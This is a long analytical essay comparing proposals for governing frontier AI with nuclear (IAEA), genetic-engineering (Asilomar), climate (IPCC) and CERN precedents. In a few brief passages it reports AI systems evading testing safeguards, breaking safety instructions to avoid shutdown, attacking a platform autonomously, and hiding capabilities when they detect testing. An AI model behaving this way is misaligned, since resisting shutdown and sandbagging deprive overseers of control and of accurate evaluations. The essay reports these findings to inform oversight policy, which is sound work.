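An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the next year, and sanctions followed. A 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and gave inspectors unusually good access. The agreement worked for a while, and inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

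On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again. Israel started bombing the next day, and American forces later struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that when Israel's attack began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That is about ten significant quantities by the measure in the table (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25). Iran then suspended cooperation, and for months the inspectors could not confirm where the material was.

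Critics who call the IAEA a failure have these cases in mind. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and catching non-compliance. His view has decent support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and domestic politics also kept countries from building the bomb, and it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed.

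For AI, the Iraqi problem may be easier to manage, at least while a model is in training. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, which is difficult to hide. The North Korean problem looks worse, because a state that withdrew from an AI treaty would keep its trained models and could copy them the same day. The IAEA's detection goals depend on the time it takes to turn stolen plutonium into a bomb, and inspectors would have almost no such time with a finished model.

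### What the AI versions would copy

OpenAI's founders also suggested in their 2023 essay that companies could start by voluntarily following the rules such an agency would be likely to set, and that individual countries could then impose them. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let national governments decide questions such as what an AI may say. But they didn't explain what would happen to a country that refused to join. Belfield supports the idea of an IAEA for AI but concedes that its early advocates in 2023 offered no substantive proposal, and he thinks this is partly why the idea met so much criticism.

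He proposes filling the gap with a second institution. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries gain access to AI, a mandate he takes almost word for word from the IAEA's founding statute. A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the role of the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Because chips soon become outdated, a country couldn't simply stockpile them and leave the agreement. A country that had lost access could regain it by complying.

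Belfield would build the agency in five stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency checks companies' published commitments and tries out remote monitoring of their chips.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps at first only to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment on a random sample of chips.

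Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA got its model agreement on full inspections only in the early 1970s. This gradual approach makes the plan more plausible politically, but each stage depends on governments keeping what they have already built. He counted American federal rules among the plan's foundations, including an executive order requiring developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the paper's date.

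China is the bigger difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency that included every major AI power would reduce the temptation to cut corners, but he judges it more likely that the agency would consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency would lack much of what made the nuclear regime valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they worked out the NPT together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Ho and colleagues found that the case for inspectors rests mainly on rivalry between states. An agency that leaves out the main rival can't do much to reduce that rivalry, because it would only assure allies about one another, and they need that assurance less.

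### The Norway–Finland initiative

The nuclear comparison got its broadest political backing so far on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a declaration at the United Nations in New York. In the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders say that AI systems have recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider founding a new international body that would set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states" once models pass certain capability thresholds.

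The original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission
- Asia, the Middle East and Oceania: Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa and North America: Kenya, South Africa and Canada

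That makes 22 people, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, but some newspapers misreported this as 22 states. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the declaration is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States and China are the two countries with the leading frontier developers.

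The comparison to the IAEA comes from the two men who launched the declaration, which does not itself mention the agency. Støre likened the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reported. Stubb said he personally preferred a body of that kind within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it was under the UN, according to a Politico interview relayed in DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. DC News interprets this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take the matter up.

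In the nuclear system, inspectors verify compliance and the Security Council can punish violations. Under the Norway–Finland wording, the institution would "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or publishing test methods, and would "convene" states once a model crossed a threshold. The leaders don't say what the states would do after meeting. They also leave out the trade at the centre of the NPT. They worry about a widening gap in access to AI and want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but they don't require any country to give something up in return.

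This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. António Guterres, who had been cautiously favourable to an IAEA for AI in 2023, welcomed the declaration, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). More than 30 states had joined by the time Støre and Stubb held an online follow-up meeting in October, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part and that experts from interested governments are due to discuss possible international mechanisms. The members have yet to negotiate the parts that would make the initiative resemble the IAEA.

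### Deterrence without inspectors

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a doctrine of deterrence by sabotage that does not require an international agency. Its methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres.

The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but the logic differs. During the Cold War, each side kept its weapons, and fear of retaliation discouraged their use. Under this doctrine, a state threatens to stop a rival from finishing its AI project, which is closer to Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The main advantage is that it doesn't need the rival's consent. But a state would have to spot a dangerous project in time, which is the kind of work inspectors do, and the 2025 strikes on Iran left outsiders knowing less about its uranium than before. Copies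 of a model stored elsewhere would also survive the bombing of a data centre.

### The general-purpose objection

Horowitz and Kahn object to the basic comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear fission has two main uses, power and weapons, and weapons dominate the politics of both. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. They argue that a system designed to stop a few countries from getting a few tonnes of material is poorly suited to software that banks, hospitals and armies all want. They add that AI has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium.

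They also argue that AI's strategic value differs from that of nuclear weapons. A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat that state. AI's value rises gradually with performance, so there is no obvious threshold for a treaty to enforce. And if freely available models are nearly as good as the best ones, a state can get most of the military and commercial benefit without developing a frontier model.

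Supporters reply that they would regulate only a small part of AI. OpenAI's founders exempted everything below their threshold, and Belfield would regulate only the largest training runs. He estimates that his agreement would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips. This answers the complaint about breadth fairly well. An agency that watched ten companies would have no reason to interfere with a bank's fraud detector, just as the IAEA doesn't inspect every hospital X-ray machine.

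This reply doesn't address models just behind the frontier. Belfield wants the compute threshold to rise so that only a few systems ever exceed it. A model dangerous enough to need inspection one year could then fall below the threshold a few years later, with the same abilities, when many more people would be able to build one. An agency could keep the old threshold, but it would soon be supervising far more than ten companies. The reply works best if the worst dangers appear only in systems well beyond today's and the agency mainly has to gain time before others catch up.

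Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make it all-or-nothing like the bomb, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's founders proposed their IAEA-style agency specifically for superintelligence. Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI will become, and someone who expects it to improve steadily, without a sharp break, has little reason to want an IAEA for it.

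In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that it was uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders pointed to a different danger, citing the recent attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That attack makes it harder to dismiss the risks of frontier systems as speculation, but it does not show that AI resembles a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and Kahn would prefer governments to upgrade existing bodies and set standards for particular uses, and their examples include the US Food and Drug Administration and ICAO. This approach might not be less strict for AI companies, since the Food and Drug Administration can keep a new medicine off the market until it has evidence that the medicine is safe and effective.

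## The case for treating AI like genetic engineering

People who doubt that AI has anything for inspectors to count, as nuclear inspectors count uranium, often turn to biology for a precedent instead. Gene splicing requires no uranium. In the 1970s the equipment was in ordinary university laboratories, often in the middle of cities, and trained biologists could learn the method from journals, so no government could have guarded every laboratory. But the researchers knew before anyone else which experiments looked dangerous, so they could hold off on those experiments and agree on how much care each kind required.

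The argument for AI is similar. Much of the danger lies in methods and model weights, which spread easily and which many laboratories can use. Developers usually learn what a new model can do before officials hear of it. On this view, inspecting materials would achieve little, and safety would depend on shared norms and on containment that gets stricter as the hazard grows. The argument applies better to cheap or copied models than to frontier models, because training a frontier model requires chips that governments may be able to control.

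### How the biologists' rules worked

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues worried that harmless bacteria might pick up genes that cause cancer, or that dangerous ones might become resistant to antibiotics. In July 1974 they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Vermeer reports that Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause, a claim that doesn't cover military laboratories.

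The pause gave the scientists time to organise a meeting. About 140 people came to Asilomar in February 1975, most of them life scientists, with some lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that research should continue, with restrictions matched to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued official guidelines based on the meeting's recommendations.

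The NIH guidelines used two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment meant working with bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed stronger barriers, though researchers could sometimes use less of one kind if they used more of the other. Since nobody had measured the risks, the NIH relied on rough signs of danger. For example, it required more containment for monkey genes than for frog genes because primate DNA seemed more likely to carry viruses that infect people. The NIH prohibited a few experiments, such as splicing in genes for potent toxins.

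The NIH began relaxing its rules on genetic engineering in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the research was safer than scientists had feared. An AI regulator might not be able to do the same, because each generation of models is more capable than the last.

The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants from anyone who broke them, and a university committee had to check the laboratory. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost federal grants as a result.

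But the guidelines did not bind companies that spent their own money, and bills in Congress to cover private research failed. The guidelines did not bind foreign governments either. Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was already running its secret biological weapons programme.

These gaps matter more for AI because investors and customers pay for frontier models, so no public agency can stop a training run by refusing a grant. A government that wanted similar power over AI companies would have to control something else they need, such as chips, or pass a law.

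### Why the scientists needed a city council

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the history of technology governance, argues that the scientific self-policing for which Asilomar is famous was only a small part of how genetic engineering came to be governed. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, opened a hearing on the research. The city then set up a review board and threatened to ban the work completely if the board could not agree on rules the city council would accept.

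The board held public meetings twice a week throughout autumn 1976, where Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to people outside the field. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The council passed an ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. It applied to all recombinant-DNA work in the city regardless of who funded it, including work by companies outside the NIH's authority. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other places wrote their own rules.

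Cambridge later became so successful in biotechnology that people called it Genetown. The essay attributes this success to the trust that public debate had built, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway. The boom better supports the weaker claim that strict local rules did not drive the industry away.

The essay compares biology with two other cases, one of which is nuclear fission. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on fission. Some refused, so he persuaded several journals to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as confirmation that fission could make a weapon, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously. AI companies that agreed to keep a dangerous method secret could tip off their rivals in the same way.

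The polygraph, or lie detector, faced no comparable restraint at the start. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, first used it on a real case in 1921. Scientists and judges largely kept it out of courtrooms, but they could not stop employers from using it. By 1983, according to a congressional estimate, American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, despite weak evidence that the tests worked. Congress did not bar most private employers from using them until 1988.

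Issues in Science and Technology concludes that self-policing is never enough, and recommends regular reviews and oversight by people outside the research community. Three cases are too few to prove that self-policing never works. The 1974 pause held for the few months before Asilomar, which suggests that scientists can restrain themselves briefly while someone writes rules. The rules then need an authority that can enforce them on people who disagree.

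### The edited babies of 2018

Scientists called for another voluntary pause in 2015, after a new tool, CRISPR, had made it much easier to edit genes precisely, including those of human embryos, whose altered DNA would pass to their descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered the embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. The experiment broke the regulations of China's health and science ministries, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it, according to Vermeer.

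The case weakens the argument for relying on researchers to see the danger first, because some did and the babies were born anyway. Early knowledge helps only if those who have it speak up and someone else can act on what they say. The harm also fell on only a few children, whereas anyone could copy dangerous AI weights once a single developer published them, so a norm against publishing them would need nearly perfect compliance.

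According to Vermeer, the first pause worked better because recombinant DNA researchers were a small community and confined the discussion to technical questions of safety. Embryo editing raised ethical questions, involved many more people and had more money behind it. After 2018, some scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, but others thought it unnecessary and unhelpful. The US National Academies and the World Health Organization both stopped short of strictly recommending one and instead proposed criteria for clinical trials. In February 2025, a conference at Asilomar marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original covered topics including biological weapons, synthetic cells and AI. It would be very hard to settle all of these with one set of laboratory rules.

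AI today looks more like embryo editing than like the biology of 1974. It has many developers and enormous commercial stakes, and its researchers disagree about how serious the risks are. In March 2023 an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Vermeer observes that even many of its authors and signatories ignored it. He thinks an incident that made the danger obvious might change the outcome.

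### Biosafety levels for AI models

AI companies have borrowed graded containment more successfully than the collective pause. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on "AI safety levels", which it "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The table compares the two schemes.

| Level | Typical microbe and laboratory | AI model, as defined in 2023 | Main precautions for the model |
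|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless bacteria on an open bench | Poses no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| 2 | Salmonella, with restricted access | Gives some information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | Tuberculosis, with air flowing inward | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that most thieves could not defeat; no release until expert testing finds no risk of catastrophe |
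| 4 | Ebola, with full suits or sealed cabinets | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is weak in one respect, because the top biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels are for systems that nobody has built. In this respect the policy is more like the 1976 guidelines, which also relied on guesses about the hazards of things no one had yet made.

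The schemes also differ in purpose. A laboratory at level 4 tries to keep Ebola in, whereas an AI company wants to sell access to its model. Anthropic therefore needed two sets of measures, one to stop people stealing a model and one to stop customers misusing it. Biosafety offers little guidance on preventing misuse by customers, but medicine regulators have more experience with products the public uses.

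### What became of the promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. The pledge did not depend on what its competitors did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, withdrew the unconditional pledge. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. It promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, until it does at least as well. Neither promise applies in a close race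 against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case.

In an accompanying explanation, Anthropic (2026) says its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic adds that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The new version stops listing specific controls for future levels, which Anthropic had found too rigid, and instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. An outsider can check a laboratory's airlocks against a list more easily than judge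 such an argument.

By Anthropic's account, the policy led the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Asilomar recommendations played a similar role for the NIH guidelines. The policy's 2026 version lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, a sensible precaution after the 2018 case.

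Anthropic's argument about rivals is hard to dismiss, and it fits the biological precedent. None of the biologists lost ground by waiting in 1974 because they paused together, but a company that pauses alone might lose ground to its rivals.

It can still choose to, and an April 2026 revision of the policy says so explicitly (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it did something similar. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training the model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, but one morning's trading is weak evidence that restraint pays.

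Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block training as well as release. Amodei also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

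A regulator with those powers would resemble the Cambridge council, which could refuse to allow the research. No such body imposed the November delay. Anthropic chose when to start it and will judge for itself in January whether the model is safe enough to train.

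## The case for a scientific panel on the climate model

When a company like Anthropic judges the safety of its own models, governments have little independent evidence to challenge it. People who favour the climate precedent would tackle that problem first, because they argue that states will not act together against a danger while each has a different account of it. They want the first institution to establish the facts and leave decisions to governments. Suleyman and his co-signatories took this view in 2023. António Guterres expressed it when the UN's new AI panel published its first assessment in July 2026, saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

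The order of events in climate policy is at least consistent with the case for a scientific panel. The IPCC was founded in 1988, and governments agreed on a climate convention four years later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* says that many people credit the panel's fifth round of reports with informing the temperature goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Whether such assessments lead to binding limits is a separate dispute.

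A government also commits to little by joining a panel. It admits no inspectors, gives up no technology and can ignore the findings. In August 2025 UN member states created the AI panel without a vote, through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States still objected once the panel had members. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," its representative said, as the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The panel has no authority over anyone, so the objection probably concerns what might follow it.

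### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists, most of whom have other jobs, review what researchers around the world have found. Under the rulebook of the IPCC (2013), a report goes through six stages:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report, what it should cover and how much to spend.
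2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses among them and can add others, aiming for a mix of expertise, regions and views.
3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They can use unpublished material only if they justify it and reviewers can see it. They grade findings by the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement, and describe rival views that have serious support.
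4. Other experts comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks.
5. Governments and experts comment on a second draft for at least eight weeks. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
6. Governments approve a short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present. They accept the long report underneath it as a whole.

Each cycle produces three of these reports, on physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. The lengths below are the author's calculations from Carbon Brief's dates.

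| Cycle | Start | Synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
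| Seventh | July 2023 | Due in 2029 | At least 5 years 6 months |

The pandemic and an unusually large number of reports lengthened the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, but each earlier cycle after the first had also taken longer than the one before it. The first took less than two years, so a new panel can evidently work quickly.

### What approval by governments buys

Delegates discuss each sentence of the summary until they reach consensus. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed how governments revise these summaries, say the process gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the findings. A minister who has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it in negotiations a year later. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) likewise says that the reports carry weight with governments partly because every member state approves them,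 and that international courts have cited them.

Governments use the same power to protect their interests. In March 2023 delegates spent a week on the summary of the sixth synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other big emitters or fuel producers weakened its message. But delegates cannot rewrite the full report, and the authors check every change to the summary against it, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Mach and colleagues also found that governments generally make the summaries longer, so they do not usually cut unwelcome findings.

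Governments' control of the timetable may be a more serious drawback. Many governments want all three reports of the seventh cycle in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on the Paris goals. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want two of them in 2029. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the IPCC's October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a decision. The meeting also left the budget unsettled. Supporters of the later date argue that scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish and review research. Kari de Pryck, who lectures at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that she saw obstruction by some countries but also legitimate concerns about inclusion.

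Scientific work has continued, and nearly 120 of the cycle's 664 authors have promised in an open letter to carry on, according to UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*. But an AI panel with the same rules would let the United States or China delay an assessment of its own companies.

### Two panels for AI

Neither of the two main AI assessments uses line-by-line approval. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the first, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in producing the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

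| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments, through the UN, in 1988 | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly, in 2025 |
| Experts | Hundreds in each cycle | More than 100 | 40, for three-year terms |
| Role of governments in choosing them | Nominate authors | 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each name an adviser | General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list |
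| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Final say over the text | Governments, for the summary | The experts | The members |
| Pace | Five to seven years | About a year, with interim updates | A year, with briefs on single topics |

The AI panels gain speed by publishing without government approval, but this leaves any government free to disown their reports. The UN partly makes up for this through its choice of members. Under the General Assembly's terms, no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The Secretary-General chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, including two each from the United States and China. All of them serve in a personal capacity, though, so an American member's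 agreement doesn't commit the US government.

The two AI reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Both involved Bengio, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for some of its most important claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A government that finds the same warning in both reports should not treat one as independent confirmation of the other.

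### The first UN assessment

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

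The members found that AI development is highly concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The benefits of AI depend heavily on local conditions. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat those who had the disease.

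The panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting now may mean relying on weak evidence, and waiting for good evidence may mean acting too late. Climate policymakers have long had the same problem, but there is less time to resolve it for AI.

The members draw no confident conclusion about whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how far AI has raised the risk that terrorists could start a pandemic. They also have little evidence on whether the more than 40 types of governance instrument now in use work. Admitting such uncertainty is one of the more useful things a panel can do, because companies and campaigners have less reason to admit it.

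The panel mostly follows its mandate not to prescribe policy, but its members call a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between states and AI developers. Even if that is true, a panel that the UN created is badly placed to say so, and governments that distrust the UN will notice the conflict of interest.

The early response was largely favourable, at least from the UN and the press. Guterres praised the report as independent science from every region. Reuters' summary in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, covered both. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. The co-chairs spoke more bluntly than the text they had signed. Ressa warned that humanity would miss the promised gains on its present course. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded,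 reports that the co-chairs presented the assessment as a common baseline for governments everywhere. The American objections to the panel predate the report, so it was unlikely to answer them.

### Findings that go out of date

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, that length would grow between three and eight times between annual reports. A five-year IPCC cycle would cover at least eight doublings, so its reports would describe systems that nobody used any more.

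An AI panel therefore has to skip much of what makes the IPCC reliable. The IPCC's two rounds of comment normally take at least 16 weeks, while the UN panel wrote its whole report in about three months. Wider consultation with outside experts will mostly come after the report. The haste shows in places. For example, the report supports a claim that AI tools have helped pupils when teachers were well prepared by citing a 2017 study of a scheme that gave children laptops, a mismatch that an outside reviewer would probably have caught.

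Both panels try to stay current by publishing more often. Bengio's group issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, between its first and second full reports. The UN panel plans briefs on pressing subjects, and its next annual report is due in May 2027. The suggested subjects for the briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets, and the panel can choose others. The list omits the abilities of frontier models, where a brief might be most useful because the evidence changes fastest.

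### No global temperature

Climate negotiators could write 1.5°C into a treaty because average temperature is a physical quantity, which many countries measure independently and can compare with records from before industrialisation. AI researchers instead have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The UN panel reports that the best score on one hard set, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

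These figures show rapid progress, but they would make poor treaty targets. The test answers may have been in a model's training data. A test also stops distinguishing between good models once they all score near 100%, and a high score in chemistry doesn't show how much harm a model will do. Measuring task length avoids this ceiling because researchers can always set longer tasks, but the measurements the panel cites cover only some kinds of software work.

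AI's effects are also hard to reduce to one number. The panel cites a study that found a relative decline of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members conclude that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, though differences in measurement might also explain some of the gap.

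The lack of a single measure is a bigger problem for negotiators than for the panel. The IPCC also assesses crop losses, adaptation and the cost of cutting emissions, which temperature readings can't measure. It does this by grading the evidence and reporting disagreements. An AI panel can do the same if it has access to the evidence.

### Evidence that companies hold

Researchers who want to study a frontier model before release need its developer's cooperation, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and according to the UN panel, they largely design the methods used to judge their own safety. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share.

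The companies being assessed also write part of the literature. In its passage on open models, the UN panel names two sources for the risk of malicious use: the International AI Safety Report and a post by Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with open ones. Anthropic may be right, but an assessor would want to check its account against evidence from someone with less at stake.

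The IPCC's rule on unpublished material would let reviewers ask to see the data behind a company's claim. But the company could refuse, and the panel would then have to leave out some of the best evidence available. The General Assembly instead requires members of the UN panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so after their appointment. It bars UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies. Disclosure can't correct bias in the research that members read, though it can reveal their own.

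Even with access to a model, evaluators could misjudge its capabilities, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Researchers are developing ways to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, but for a closed model they need the developer to give them access to that activity. The panel suggests deeper access for trusted evaluators. It also favours monitoring after release, and notes that the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Such reports would not cover a model that a company still uses only internally.

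A panel with the power to demand companies' test results could write a much better assessment. But governments would have to grant it that power by law, which would make joining a bigger commitment. The United States has already objected even to a panel with no power to demand information.

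## The case for a shared laboratory on the model of CERN

Governments could jointly fund a laboratory that trains its own frontier models. Its scientists could examine a model at every stage of training without having to ask companies for evidence, and the governments could decide together what to release. Advocates call this "a CERN for AI". *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the label to Gary Marcus, who wanted generous funding for basic research and results shared worldwide.

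One argument for a shared laboratory is cost. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that Europe would need €30–35 billion over three years to build a world-class AI developer, too much for any single European state or company. That is about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund, according to the International Center for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment*. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that big American technology companies planned to spend far more, over $600 billion, on data centres in 2026, though much of that spending is for serving customers, not training new models.

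Advocates also say that safety research is a public good. If one company finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use it, though only that company paid for the research. Companies will therefore do less of this research than the world needs, and governments can fund the rest, as they do for basic physics.

The most ambitious argument is that a joint project could replace the race between AI developers. A company that spends six months on safety may lose its lead to a rival, but if the rivals all work in one project, none of them gains by rushing. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to merge frontier efforts into a single, highly secure project for this sort of reason, and says the idea deserves more serious study than it has received. The argument works only if every important developer joins.

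### What CERN's founders agreed

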